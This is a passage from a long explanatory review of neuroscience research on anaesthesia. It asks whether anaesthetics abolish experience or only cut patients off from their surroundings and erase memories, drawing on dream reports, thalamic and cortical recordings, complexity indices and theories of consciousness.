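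Windt concludes that researchers should trust dream reports by default if they collect them promptly and under good conditions, because an experience during sleep is the best explanation of such reports. Trusting a report in this way doesn't require every detail to be accurate. *What I make up when I wake up* takes a middle position, in which people have experiences during sleep but the waking mind often fabricates much of the story they tell.

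The anaesthesia experiments only partly meet Windt's conditions. The interviews were fairly prompt, but the participants still had a sedative in their blood, and their answers could change within minutes. Five times in Valli's experiment, a man said "yes" when first asked about dreaming but could recall no content at the full interview. Nine times, a man was unsure at first and then described a dream. He may have needed time to retrieve it, or he may have drifted off again during the scan or filled in a story. The experiments also had no equivalent of the lucid dreamer's signal.

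Facial expression on waking is one sign of dreaming that doesn't depend on what patients say. Matus, Kvolik and colleagues (2022), in *Bispectral Index Monitoring and Observer Rating Scale Correlate with Dreaming*, found that patients who reported dreams had more pleasant expressions as they woke than those who didn't. That fits a pleasant dream just before waking, but a patient might also smile because propofol had left them in a good mood, or because they had just "remembered" a dream they never experienced.

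It is reasonable to believe a volunteer who wakes from light sedation and describes a detailed scene. The report is more credible because light sedation resembles sleep, and most people accept that sleepers dream. This argument weakens as the dose rises and the brain becomes less like a sleeping one.

### Why surgical patients report so few dreams

Sikka, Hu and Heifets think the gap between the clinical trials and the experiments probably reflects fragile memory rather than a difference in how often people dream. Hospital interviews often take place hours later, after a noisy awakening and a mixture of drugs. Two studies they cite found more dream reports when staff asked immediately after removing the breathing tube than when they waited until the recovery room. Valli and colleagues cite studies of general anaesthesia without ketamine in which 22 to 28 per cent of patients reported a dream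 when asked straight away. These rates are several times those in the large trials but well below those in most of the volunteer experiments.

Drugs that impair memory can also reduce dream reports. In one study, patients given scopolamine, the drug Dennett considered closest to his imaginary amnestic, reported fewer dreams than those given atropine. Four studies found fewer dream reports with benzodiazepines, though seven found no effect. None of these results can show whether the drug prevented the dream or only the memory of it.

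Dose may explain much of the rest. In the experiment where everyone dreamed on ketamine, none of the six volunteers on propofol reacted to stimulation or reported a dream on waking. The group was tiny and they might have forgotten their dreams, but forgetting alone could explain the result only if it was much more complete than in the experiments with lighter anaesthesia. However, Valli and colleagues found no relation between drug concentration and whether the men remembered an experience, and 22 of 31 described one after the highest dose. These concentrations were all fairly low, so a larger difference in dose might still matter.

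The Stanford protocol can't separate the two explanations because its ten quiet minutes under light sedation both protect the memory of an earlier dream and give the patient time to have a new one. A useful trial would keep the drugs and the speed of waking the same for everyone, and randomise only how soon staff ask about dreams. In a second trial, staff could vary how long patients spend under light sedation and ask everyone about dreams as soon as they wake. If patients given more time reported many more dreams, most of those extra dreams probably began after the deep anaesthesia had ended.

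## How anaesthetics cut the brain off from the outside world

An anaesthetised volunteer who dreams of a holiday while headphones play sentences is unaware of their surroundings, although the sound still reaches their ears. Most explanations involve the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and its connections with the cortex. Researchers often summarise these explanations as "thalamocortical disconnection".

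### The loop between thalamus and cortex

The thalamus consists of many clusters of neurons called nuclei, some of which are sensory relays. These receive signals from the eyes, ears and skin and pass them to the primary sensory areas of the cortex. When a person hears speech, the auditory relay sends the signal to the primary auditory cortex, which sends it on to areas that identify words and their meanings. Neuroscientists call this feedforward signalling. Feedback runs the other way, from later areas to earlier ones and from the cortex to the thalamus. It carries context, such as which word is likely to come next.

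Other thalamic nuclei help regulate arousal. *Local orchestration of distributed functional patterns supporting loss and restoration of consciousness* describes the central thalamus as an intermediary between the cortex and the arousal systems in the brainstem and basal forebrain. Some central thalamic neurons, called matrix cells, send signals across wide areas of the cortex's top layer. A drug that suppressed them could affect much of the cortex without blocking any one sense.

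"Thalamocortical disconnection" can mean that signals from the senses no longer affect what the person experiences, or that the cortex loses something it needs to have any experience at all. A patient who dreams through an operation is disconnected only in the first sense. The disconnection hypothesis requires only that sense, while the abolition hypothesis requires the second. The two senses are easy to confuse because many papers call anyone unaware of their surroundings "disconnected", whether or not they are dreaming.

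### Weaker relays and slower firing

Anaesthetics weaken the sensory relays without shutting them off. Kordas describes experiments in which propofol made relay neurons from mice less able to add up incoming signals and so less likely to fire. In rats, a high concentration of isoflurane gas made relay neurons fire briefly at the start of a whisker movement instead of throughout it. The touch signal still reached the thalamus, but the cortex no longer received the sustained part of it.

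Neurons in the cortex also fire less under anaesthesia, and at more restricted times. Bastos, Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Neural effects of propofol-induced unconsciousness and its reversal using thalamic stimulation*, recorded from the brains of macaques. Cortical neurons fired six to eight times a second in the awake animals, less than once a second after the first large dose of propofol, and once or twice a second on a lower maintenance dose. Under propofol, they fired mostly in short bursts called Up states, separated by nearly silent Down states, in a cycle of about a second. Few neurons are ready to pass on a signal that arrives during a Down state.

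It is less clear how these slow waves affect communication between distant areas. Recordings from inside the human brain suggested that the waves are not synchronised between areas, so two areas are seldom active at the same time. Bastos and colleagues instead found that the waves became more synchronised, and they consider the earlier idea less well supported.

Slow waves may isolate the loop between the thalamus and cortex from the senses while it keeps running. Kordas cites a study in which, after volunteers stopped responding, their slow waves grew with the dose of propofol and then levelled off. Around that point, the thalamus and cortex stopped reacting to outside stimulation but kept exchanging signals with each other. This is what one would expect of a brain that can still dream but can't hear, although it doesn't prove that the volunteers were dreaming.

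### Dendrites that no longer drive the cell

Layer 5 pyramidal cells provide much of the cortex's output. Each has a cell body deep in the cortex and a long branch, the apical dendrite, that reaches up to the top layer. Sensory signals arrive mainly near the cell body, while feedback and signals from the higher-order thalamus (nuclei that mostly communicate with the cortex rather than the senses) arrive near the far end of the dendrite. The cell can therefore combine sensory signals with their context.

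Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum tested whether anaesthesia breaks the link between the two ends. According to ECN Berlin's *General Anesthesia Decouples Cortical Pyramidal Neurons*, they used light to activate the far ends of the dendrites in mice. The cell bodies fired strongly in awake mice but not under any of three anaesthetics. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* (2026) lists these as ketamine, isoflurane and urethane, and reports that silencing a higher-order nucleus of the thalamus also uncoupled the dendrites from the cell bodies. Feedback could therefore still reach the cell but have little effect on its output.

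Phillips, Bachmann and Storm had already proposed in *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells* (2018) that a loss of this kind might be a common pathway by which general anaesthetics affect the mind. The mouse result supports this proposal, but the experiment did not test propofol, and ketamine complicates the interpretation. If the doses of ketamine that leave people dreaming also uncouple human dendrites, a person can have experiences without this link, and uncoupling would explain a loss of contact with the outside world better than a loss of all experience. However, the mice may have been more deeply anaesthetised than the people who dreamed.

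Anaesthetics also change how layer 5 cells fire as a group. Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022) found that several anaesthetics made these cells fire in step across large distances in mice, as reported in *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*. They saw no consistent change of this kind in any other type of cortical cell. Neurons that fire together can carry less varied information than neurons that fire independently, so even a normal number of spikes might convey little.

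### How far a sound travels

Anaesthetics tend to weaken feedback before they weaken feedforward signalling. In 18 surgical patients discussed by Kordas, feedback from frontal to parietal cortex was stronger before anaesthesia than signals in the opposite direction. Propofol or sevoflurane weakened the feedback and reduced this difference, which returned when the patients responded again. In mouse cortex, isoflurane suppressed responses to feedback from other cortical areas more than responses to feedforward signals or to input from the thalamus. It had a similar effect in the fly brain.

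Ketamine also weakened frontal feedback in patients while leaving feedforward signalling relatively intact. Since people often have vivid experiences on ketamine, losing this feedback probably doesn't mean losing experience.

Early responses to sound often survive anaesthesia. Kordas describes an experiment in which macaques under propofol heard various sounds, and researchers could still tell from activity in the auditory cortex which sound had played. Responses in later areas were weak or absent even during Up states, so the silence of Down states can't fully explain why those areas responded so little.

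Surgeons sometimes place electrodes inside a patient's brain to plan an operation, and researchers can use these to track responses to sound more closely in people. They play short sequences of notes. In a local deviation, the last note differs from those just before it. In a global deviation, the whole sequence breaks a pattern set over many sequences, so the brain must keep track of events for longer to detect it. Responses to global deviations were already much weaker in sedated patients who still answered questions, and disappeared when the patients stopped responding. After that, responses to local deviations survived mainly in the auditory cortex.

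*Modulation of Auditory Novelty Processing by Dexmedetomidine and Natural Sleep* (Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the loss of local-deviation responses outside the auditory cortex may indicate loss of consciousness under propofol. The timing fits a loss of responsiveness, but a dreaming patient might show the same pattern, so it could equally indicate lost contact with the outside world.

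*Disentangling Disconnection and Unconsciousness* (Casey, 2023) separated dreaming from awareness of the surroundings. Casey and colleagues gave 18 volunteers dexmedetomidine and played them a tone several times, then a new tone several times, and so on. They woke the volunteers repeatedly to ask whether they had been having experiences and whether they had been aware of the room. In volunteers who had been aware of the room, the first tone at a new pitch produced a P3, a brain wave that typically follows a surprising event by about 300 milliseconds, but the repeated tones did not. In volunteers who had been having experiences but were unaware of the room, the repeated tones produced a P3 too.

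The team then used a mathematical model to estimate how the auditory areas influenced one another. Familiar tones produced more feedback during disconnection, especially from the right superior temporal gyrus, a later auditory area, to the right primary auditory cortex. In simulations, these changes were enough to produce the new P3. Casey and colleagues concluded that the sleeping listener's brain had stopped predicting sounds normally and responded to each one as unexpected.

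This conflicts with any simple theory that disconnection is a loss of feedback. The two results may be compatible, since one concerns feedback within the auditory system under dexmedetomidine and the other concerns frontal feedback under propofol, sevoflurane and ketamine. The feedback estimate also comes from scalp recordings, so it depends on the team's model of the network. Either way, the volunteers were unaware of sounds that their brains still reacted to strongly, which rules out a relay that blocks everything.

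### Scanning the loss of contact

Comparing a drugged brain with an undrugged one shows all of the drug's effects, including those unrelated to contact with the outside world. In *Foundations of Human Consciousness*, Annalotta Scheinin and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by using serial awakening to compare people with themselves at a constant dose. They used positron emission tomography (PET) to measure brain blood flow before and after each waking in the 39 men whose dreams Valli and colleagues later analysed.

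As the men regained contact, activity rose in the thalamus, in the front and back of the cingulate cortex (a strip on the inner side of each hemisphere) and in the angular gyri of the parietal lobes. Activity in these regions fell when the men lost contact or fell asleep without drugs. Both drugs suppressed much of the rest of the cortex even at doses that left the men responsive. Scheinin and colleagues concluded that widespread cortical suppression is not enough to disconnect a person, though it may be necessary.

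The dose changed in some comparisons. Only two of the 13 men whom the team woke from propofol became unresponsive again without more of the drug, so to study the loss of contact, the team had to compare the unresponsive dose with the slightly lower dose before it. A change in dose is less likely to explain the dexmedetomidine results, because most of the men woken from that drug became unresponsive again at the same dose.

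Most of the men described inner experiences when woken, so many were presumably having them while the network was less active. The scans link the network with awareness of the surroundings, but are much weaker evidence of a link with experience itself. Scheinin and colleagues nevertheless call the network "fundamental for human consciousness".

For *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia with Propofol*, the Finnish group then gave 160 young men either a placebo or one of four anaesthetics, including S-ketamine, a form of ketamine. The doses were intended to make half the men on each drug unresponsive. For 40 minutes, the men heard a recorded request every two and a half minutes to press two handles twice. Meanwhile, their brain cells took up and trapped a radioactive form of sugar. The trapped sugar still showed how active each brain region had been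 under the drug, so the team could wake and interview the men before scanning them.

| Drug | Connected | Disconnected | Lower thalamic metabolism when disconnected | Inner experience reported by disconnected men |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Propofol | 21 | 15 | Yes | 4 of 11 |
| Dexmedetomidine | 13 | 20 | Yes, but a smaller difference | 15 of 18 |
| Sevoflurane | 5 | 30 | Yes | 5 of 11 |
| S-ketamine | 10 | 7 | No | No immediate interviews |

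(The table leaves out 19 men who switched between responding and not responding too often to classify.)

The difference was greatest in the central medial nucleus, part of the central thalamus. Thalamic metabolism also followed the men's state more closely than it followed the drug concentration in their blood. Even the connected men had lower metabolism in large parts of the cortex than the placebo group did, which supports the earlier conclusion that cortical suppression alone doesn't disconnect a person.

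The dexmedetomidine group is the best evidence here against the idea that the thalamus switches all experience on and off. Fifteen of 18 disconnected men reported experiences from a period when their thalamic metabolism was low. If that state abolished experience, they should have had nothing to report, unless the experiences all came from brief interruptions of that state or from the moments of waking.

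Men given S-ketamine lost contact with the outside world without any drop in thalamic metabolism, so there may be more than one way to disconnect a brain. But the researchers could not interview any of the seven unresponsive men immediately, and some may have heard the recording and been unable to act on it.

That problem extends to the other drugs. Of all the men who had answered commands, only one later remembered any outside event. Since the interviews failed to detect awareness in men who were plainly aware, they can hardly confirm that the unresponsive men had none. The team points out that awareness was also rare in its earlier experiments, which interviewed people sooner, so most of the unresponsive men probably had lost contact with the outside world.

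Both studies also compared unresponsive people with responsive ones. Cecconi, Montupil and colleagues (2024), in *Cerebral characterization of sensory gating in disconnected dreaming states during propofol anesthesia*, argue that such a comparison may pick up arousal or the ability to respond instead of contact with the outside world. They planned to play tones to lightly sedated volunteers, wake them, and ask whether they had been dreaming and whether they had noticed the tones. They could then compare unresponsive dreamers who noticed the tones with those who didn't. This should also help show whether the signal fails at the thalamus or later, on its way from primary to higher auditory cortex.

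### Rousing anaesthetised monkeys

To test whether the thalamus causes any of these changes, Bastos and colleagues put electrodes into the central thalamus of two of their macaques and ran a current through them for 28.5 seconds at a time while propofol continued to flow. They scored the monkeys from 0 to 6 according to whether they opened their eyes, moved their limbs more and blinked at a puff of air. A strong enough current roused the animals. Their cortical neurons fired about 2.5 times a second instead of once, and the slow waves weakened. Some effects outlasted the current by a minute or so.

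The current only partly reversed the effects of propofol in the monkeys. The blink response recovered about a third of the way to its waking level, and muscle tone hardly changed. The current also had effects of its own, raising heart rate and one of the faster rhythms in the frontal cortex above their waking levels.

*Brain state identification and neuromodulation to promote recovery of consciousness* (2024) describes a similar experiment by Redinbaugh and colleagues, who roused macaques by stimulating the central lateral nucleus at 50 pulses a second. In *Deep brain stimulation of the thalamus restores signatures of consciousness* (2022), Tasserie, Uhrig and colleagues also played sequences of sounds during the stimulation. The current woke the animals and increased activity in their prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex. It also restored the brain's responses to changes in the pattern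 of sounds, including changes that can be detected only by keeping track of a longer sequence.

These experiments show that activity in the central thalamus can cause arousal. They don't show that propofol works by suppressing that activity, because stimulating the thalamus could rouse an animal even if the drug works in some other way. The monkeys also couldn't report what they had experienced before the current came on. They might have gone from no experience to some, or from dreaming to being aware of the laboratory.

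The responses to sound make it more likely that the roused monkeys were aware of their surroundings rather than moving by reflex. It is less certain that this recovery depends on the central thalamus in particular. Stimulating a control site, the ventrolateral thalamus, did not rouse the animals, but *A thalamic perspective of (un)consciousness in pharmacological and pathological states in humans* (2026) points out that the team did not run the sound test there. *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown* (2026) reports that propofol also lowered a measure of how well macaque brains integrate information, and central thalamic stimulation raised it again. But the animals became responsive at the same time, so the measure could reflect either wakefulness or experience.

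Injecting a drug into the thalamus is a more direct test of how anaesthetics work. According to Kordas, injecting gaboxadol into the central medial nucleus was enough to anaesthetise rats. Gaboxadol activates a class of GABA receptors outside the synapses. Diazepam, which acts on other GABA receptors, did not anaesthetise them when injected there. Suppressing this nucleus with at least one drug can therefore anaesthetise an animal, but rats can't report whether they dreamed while anaesthetised.

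### Whether the cortex fails first

The rival view is that anaesthetics act mainly on the cortex, and the thalamus becomes less active because many of its signals come from the cortex. The PET scan in the four-drug study can't rule this out, since it averages activity over 40 minutes and so can't show which region's activity fell first.

Several findings favour the cortex. Sedation suppresses much of it before people lose contact with the outside world. In the mouse experiment, feedback within the cortex was more sensitive to isoflurane than input from the thalamus was. Researchers have also made mice more sensitive to volatile anaesthetics by acting on the cortex alone, silencing pyramidal cells in the medial prefrontal cortex, and less sensitive by activating those cells.

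Other experiments fit the cortical view less well. Researchers activated layer 5 cells in one hemisphere of anaesthetised mice and replaced its slow waves with steady firing, but the mice stayed unresponsive. Perhaps activating one hemisphere wasn't enough, or perhaps steady firing isn't the same as normal activity. In rats given propofol, fast activity changed in the central medial thalamus before the cortex, but under dexmedetomidine it changed in both at about the same time. No single order seems to hold for every drug, and timing alone can't establish a cause.

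*Windows to Consciousness* (2025) suggests that anaesthetics probably degrade the contents of consciousness by acting on the cortex and reduce arousal by acting on deeper structures. This fits the scans reasonably well. A sedated person's cortex might already be working poorly while they can still press a handle, and a further fall in thalamic activity might then cut them off from their surroundings. It would also explain why the layer 5 experiment failed to wake the mice. But the explanation has not had a strong test, and it doesn't cover S-ketamine.

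### Separate chemistry for contact and experience

Casey discusses an earlier proposal that noradrenaline keeps a person connected to the outside world, while acetylcholine supports experience itself. During REM sleep, the neurons that supply noradrenaline barely fire, but acetylcholine remains plentiful. People woken from REM sleep report dreams 77 per cent of the time. In non-REM sleep, acetylcholine is lower too, and Casey cites a dream-report rate of 34 per cent.

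Dexmedetomidine suppresses noradrenaline, so the proposal predicts vivid inner experience without awareness of the room, as 15 of the 18 men reported. Physostigmine, a drug that raises acetylcholine, can wake people from propofol anaesthesia. This is some evidence for acetylcholine's role, although people who wake regain contact with the outside world as well as experience.

Casey also holds that scopolamine, which blocks some of acetylcholine's receptors, prevents dreaming under propofol, but the drug may only have made patients forget their dreams. The sleep figures are uncertain too, since Valli and colleagues' participants reported experiences after about 70 per cent of awakenings from non-REM sleep, twice the rate Casey cites. The proposal explains the loss of contact with the outside world under dexmedetomidine better than it explains what would stop experience altogether.

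## How to tell that experience has stopped

People on dexmedetomidine can lose awareness of their surroundings and still dream. According to the abolition hypothesis, an adequate general anaesthetic stops the dreaming too. The anaesthetists Christian Guay and Emery Brown take this view in Scientific American, describing general anaesthesia as a temporary and reversible coma, and that kind of unconsciousness as oblivion without any subjective experience.

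### Blank reports and a silent cortex

Some people, including some of the men Valli and colleagues studied, have nothing to report even when researchers wake them and ask at once. If amnesia caused these blanks, it must have erased some experiences completely while sparing others at similar doses. This is possible, because after other awakenings men were sure they had experienced something but couldn't say what. Slightly stronger amnesia may erase the whole memory instead of only its content.

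The case that anaesthesia abolishes experience is stronger at higher doses. At high enough doses of propofol or a volatile gas, the EEG shows burst suppression, in which bursts of large waves alternate with nearly flat stretches that often last several seconds. More drug lengthens the flat stretches until the bursts disappear. Anaesthetists grade the pattern by the suppression ratio, the share of the last minute or so in which the EEG was flat. During a flat stretch, nearly all cortical neurons stop firing, although some cells in the thalamus keep firing.

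A flat stretch of EEG is the hardest case for the amnesia hypothesis, which holds that the brain produces an experience and then fails to store it. This does happen in a talkative patient on midazolam, because most of the cortex is working and only memory is missing. During a flat stretch, almost nothing is happening in the cortex that could produce an experience for the patient to forget. A defender of the hypothesis could place the experience in deeper structures, but would then have to explain why damage to the cortex so reliably changes what people see, hear and feel.

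The defender could also say that experience occurs during the bursts. A touch or a noise can set off a burst, so an incision might too. Some of the brain's organisation also survives deep burst suppression. Kordas describes recordings from the surface of the human brain in which slow network activity persisted, as did the coupling between a slower and a faster rhythm. Kordas thinks that such remnants are not enough for conscious access when distant areas can no longer coordinate flexibly. They are weak evidence that a patient feels anything.

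The bigger limitation is that most surgery takes place under lighter anaesthesia. An anaesthetist who keeps the BIS between 40 and 60 should see little burst suppression, so this argument applies to only a small part of most operations. It also doesn't apply to ketamine, which makes the EEG alternate between slow waves and bursts of fast gamma activity. Chauhan and Khan mention a proposal that this pattern is ketamine's counterpart to burst suppression, but patients stay unresponsive after it fades, so it is a poor guide to the depth of anaesthesia.

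### How the brain responds to a magnetic pulse

At ordinary surgical depths the cortex is still active, and the question is whether its activity is of the kind that supports experience. The perturbational complexity index (PCI), which Adenauer Casali, Marcello Massimini and colleagues introduced in 2013, is the best-known attempt to measure this. They reasoned that in a conscious brain the parts affect one another widely but don't all do the same thing, so a local disturbance should produce a response that is both widespread and varied. Researchers calculate the index as follows:

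1. They hold a magnetic coil against the head and deliver a brief pulse, which makes neurons in a small patch of cortex fire. They repeat this a few hundred times.
2. An EEG cap records the response for about a third of a second after each pulse. Averaging the recordings removes most activity unrelated to the pulse, and software estimates where in the cortex the remaining signal came from.
3. They compare the response at every location and moment with the activity before the pulse, writing 1 where it differs significantly and 0 where it doesn't. The result is a binary matrix with a row for each location and a column for each moment.
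4. A Lempel–Ziv algorithm, of the kind that compresses computer files, works through the matrix and counts the distinct patterns needed to rebuild it. A brief local response needs few patterns, and so does a single wave that looks the same everywhere. A response that spreads and keeps changing needs many.
5. They normalise the count, because a large matrix contains more patterns than a small one, and a matrix that is nearly all zeros compresses well whatever the arrangement of its ones.

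If *c* is the number of patterns, *L* the number of entries in the matrix and *p* the share of entries that are 1, then

PCI = *c* · log<sub>2</sub>*L* / (*L* · *H*), where *H* = −*p* log<sub>2</sub>*p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*).

The formula compares the count with that of a random matrix of the same size and share of ones. A value near 0 means a very simple response, and a value near 1 means one as hard to compress as random noise. In the original experiments, awake people scored between 0.44 and 0.67, and people in deep sleep or under anaesthesia scored about 0.3 or less.

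Under propofol the pulse typically produces a large, simple wave. Neurons near the coil respond and then fall silent, which stops the activity that would otherwise continue in other areas. Kordas reports that direct electrical stimulation of the cortex also produces simpler responses under propofol and sevoflurane. So even at doses that leave the EEG active, the cortex loses much of its ability to respond in complex ways. This loss is the best evidence that anaesthesia abolishes experience at depths short of burst suppression.

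### Six volunteers on each drug

In 2015 Simone Sarasso and colleagues tested whether PCI follows experience or only responsiveness. They gave 18 volunteers enough propofol, xenon or ketamine to make them unresponsive, six on each drug, and measured PCI. A measure of responsiveness alone would have put all 18 in the same group. PCI was low in the volunteers on propofol and xenon, who reported no dreams on waking, but high in all six on ketamine, who described long, vivid dreams.

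PCI perfectly matches whether people reported dreaming, but so does the drug they were given. Everyone on ketamine reported a dream, and nobody on propofol or xenon did. Ketamine might therefore keep the cortex's responses complex and separately cause dreams, while propofol might simplify the responses and separately erase the memory of dreams. The experiment can't rule out either possibility, because it tested only three drugs and dream reports didn't vary among people given the same one.

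Xenon is evidence against one version of this objection. Like ketamine, it blocks NMDA receptors, yet volunteers given xenon had low PCI and reported no dreams. Blocking the receptor can't by itself explain the ketamine result, though the two drugs differ in other ways.

To separate the effects of the drug from those of dreaming, researchers would have to compare people who dreamed with people who did not, on the same drug at the same dose. The propofol experiment by Bajwa and colleagues had roughly this design, but it produced very few reports of no experience. Since some volunteers dream on propofol and others report no experience, a larger experiment should be feasible.

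Complexity also doesn't simply track how conscious someone is. Chauhan and Khan report that low doses of ketamine raise the complexity of the spontaneous EEG above its normal waking level, but few people would say that a mildly intoxicated volunteer is more conscious than a sober one. According to Kordas, cortical activity becomes slower and less complex at deeper levels of ketamine anaesthesia.

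### What else the markers follow

PCI needs a magnetic coil and a cap of electrodes, so researchers have looked for signs of unconsciousness in ordinary EEG. Most compared responsive people with unresponsive ones, which does not separate the loss of experience from the loss of contact with the surroundings.

Cameron Casey and colleagues repeatedly woke people from sedation and sleep to separate experience from awareness of the surroundings. In 2022 they reported EEG differences between people who were having experiences without awareness of their surroundings and people who reported no experience. In 2024 they tested ten published EEG measures in the same way. Many changed with the presence of experience, but all of those also changed with awareness of the surroundings, so none was specific to experience.

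An anaesthetist who sees such a marker fall therefore can't tell whether the patient has stopped having any experience or has only stopped perceiving the operating theatre. Either would reassure someone worried about surgical pain, but only the first would support the abolition hypothesis.

Animal experiments can also compare a brain that is awake despite the anaesthetic still in it with one that is not awake. *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity* (Pal, Li and colleagues, 2020) analysed recordings from rats breathing sevoflurane at surgical concentrations. Infusing carbachol, a drug that mimics acetylcholine, into the prefrontal cortex woke the rats while they were still breathing the gas. Carbachol in the parietal cortex did not wake them, nor did noradrenaline in either region.

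The team measured complexity from the spontaneous EEG, without delivering a pulse to the brain. They converted each channel into ones and zeros, according to whether its amplitude was above or below average, and counted the patterns. They then divided by the count from scrambled signals with the same mix of frequencies, so that a shift towards faster waves could not by itself raise the score. Most of the rats had only five electrodes. Seven more had 30, but noise spoiled the recordings from three of them.

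Complexity rose by a similar amount in the rats that woke and the rats that stayed anaesthetised, and slow waves weakened in both. Connectivity, measured by how well fast gamma activity was coordinated between cortical areas, remained poor even in the rats that woke and recovered only after the gas was turned off.

Pal and colleagues conclude that the level of consciousness can vary independently of all these measures. This is convincing for connectivity, provided that a rat that wakes up is conscious. It suggests that some of the disconnection seen in anaesthetised brains is a drug effect that has little to do with consciousness. The conclusion is weaker for complexity, because the team judged consciousness by wakefulness. A rat lying on its side with a complex EEG may have been unconscious, or it may have been dreaming, like the volunteers on ketamine.

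### Hearing stories under propofol

In *Plasticity and Language in the Anesthetized Human Hippocampus*, Katlowitz and colleagues (2026) found that the anaesthetised brain does much more with speech than register the sound, which is more than one might expect if deep propofol anaesthesia abolishes experience. They recorded from patients having part of one temporal lobe removed to treat epilepsy. After taking out the outer part of the lobe, the surgeons paused for up to half an hour and slid a probe about as thin as a hair into the hippocampus, which they were also about to remove. Propofol was the main anaesthetic, and the BIS was between 45 and 60.

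Three patients heard tones and four heard about seven minutes of podcast stories, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Is the Unconscious Mind Aware of Its Surroundings?* None of the seven consciously remembered any of it. By the last round of peer review, the study also had a comparison group who listened to the podcast while awake. Three people in that group had also heard it under anaesthesia.

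| Recording | Patients | Neurons |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tones under propofol | 3 | 172 |
| Tones under propofol, analysis of odd tones | 2 | 150 |
| Speech under propofol | 4 | 375 |
| Speech while awake | 10 | 356 |

One tone in five differed in pitch from the rest. A computer used the firing of the neurons to identify which of the two pitches had sounded, and was right about 65 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. It could barely detect whether a tone was the odd one out. Its accuracy ranged from chance to 53 per cent, and in one of the two patients this result was not significant over the whole session. Slower electrical signals from the same probes allowed somewhat better detection of the odd tones, with 62 per cent accuracy at best. Detection improved over about ten minutes.

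The speech results are more striking. Many neurons fired differently for different categories of meaning, or for nouns and verbs. They also tended to fire slightly more for words that a language model rated as unlikely in context. The correlation averaged only 0.06, but it was significant in 246 of the 375 neurons, and the average in awake patients was 0.04. The meanings of the next few words also partly predicted a neuron's firing, about as well under propofol as in awake people.

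The referees pressed hard on how to interpret all this. One called the original claims much too strong for the data, which at that stage included only two speech patients and nobody awake. The team then added two more speech patients and the awake group. Other objections led the team to soften its claims:

- The improvement with odd tones might not be learning. The depth of anaesthesia could have drifted, and the team did not have the BIS records to check. The neurons could also have been adapting to the common tone. The title changed from "learning" to "plasticity", a broader word that covers adaptation.
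- Neurons that carry information about the next word need not be predicting it. Neighbouring words in a story are related, so a neuron that responds to the current word and its context will tell you something about the next one too. The team accepted that active prediction does not necessarily follow.
- The team had reported that future words were easier to decode under anaesthesia than in awake patients. A referee thought this so odd that it suggested noisy data, and a closer analysis found no significant difference.

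The referees were eventually satisfied, and one predicted that the paper would have a strong impact. *Nature* has since published two corrections, one in June 2026 and an *Author Correction* (2026) on 1 September, so some published figures may differ from those the referees saw. The effects are small and the patients few, but the speech results would be hard to explain as a response to sound alone.

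### Experience or processing without it

Baylor College of Medicine's *Researchers discover advanced language processing in the unconscious human brain* presents the results as a sign that understanding language does not require consciousness. This assumes that the patients were unconscious, which the team inferred from the anaesthetic without isolating a forearm or asking the patients to do anything. A supporter of the amnesia hypothesis could argue instead that, if the hippocampus responds to a story in much the same way in anaesthetised and awake people, the anaesthetised people may also have been listening and then forgotten it.

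One referee mentioned experiments that lend this reply some support. When researchers flash pictures so that awake people see some and miss others, hippocampal neurons respond differently to the pictures people see. But the same referee also cited recordings in which propofol and sleep weakened responses to sound in the higher auditory cortex. The referee suggested that the hippocampus might keep recognising patterns after the auditory cortex had stopped supporting conscious hearing.

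The referee's suggestion is more plausible. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides can no longer form lasting memories of events, but they still see, hear and feel pain. Hippocampal activity therefore isn't necessary for experience, and the priming experiments suggest that a brain can process words without experiencing them. An anaesthetist quoted in Scientific American's *The brain processes overheard words under anesthesia* thinks the recordings fit those experiments.

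The recordings rule out one simple argument for abolition, that the anaesthetised brain can't extract meaning and so has nothing to experience. Katlowitz and colleagues suggest that propofol spares some processing of what the patient hears but disrupts the later consolidation of the memory, which is the kind of failure the amnesia hypothesis would require.

### What theories of consciousness require

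Whether the patients heard the stories depends partly on what experience requires, and neuroscientists disagree about that.

According to global workspace theory, the brain processes many things at once unconsciously. A person becomes conscious of one of them when the brain broadcasts it to the systems for speech, memory, planning and action. A supporter can accept that neurons in the hippocampus responded to words and still hold that the patients heard nothing, because activity in one region is not a broadcast. The theory also explains why a patient who squeezes twice to signal pain is probably conscious, since the question has reached several systems at once. In patients who dream under ketamine, the brain would still be broadcasting material it generated itself.

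Recurrent processing theory, developed by the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, sets a lower threshold for consciousness. On this theory, a sensation becomes conscious when later sensory areas send signals back to earlier ones and the exchange continues for a while, even if the information never reaches speech or memory. The theory is therefore more compatible with the amnesia hypothesis than the others are. Anaesthetics often weaken this feedback, which supports the view that they abolish experience, but some local exchange might survive. Recordings from the hippocampus can't show whether it does for hearing, because the relevant exchange would take place in the auditory cortex.

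According to higher-order theories, a person consciously hears a word only if their brain also represents them as hearing it. Many supporters look for this extra representation in the prefrontal cortex. A neuron that distinguishes "cat" from "pen" represents the word but not the person's hearing of it, so the recordings are compatible with no experience. A low PCI doesn't directly show that the extra representation is missing, but a cortex that can respond only in simple ways seems unlikely to support it. On these theories, people who dream under ketamine must still have the extra representation, although they can't respond.

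Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies experience with the way the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. PCI grew out of this idea, but it is not Φ, the theory's own quantity, which nobody can calculate for a whole brain. The theory fits the results of Sarasso and colleagues well. Neurons tuned to words are nearly irrelevant to it, because their tuning doesn't show how integrated the system is. The theory also implies, unusually, that neurons that are silent during burst suppression can contribute to experience, but only if they are still able to respond. A supporter would therefore not accept a flat EEG alone as proof of unconsciousness, and would want to know how the cortex responds when disturbed.

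Katlowitz and colleagues also mention Dennett's later (1991) view that the brain builds consciousness by repeatedly revising its account of what is happening. Anaesthesia might interrupt this revision. Dennett argued that over a fraction of a second there may be no fact about whether someone had an experience and lost it or never had it. If he was right, the amnesia and abolition hypotheses don't differ over such short periods, but they still differ for a patient who is in pain for a minute and then forgets it.

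All four main theories are consistent with deep propofol anaesthesia abolishing experience. They differ most on lighter states, where parts of the brain still process what is happening but no longer work together normally.

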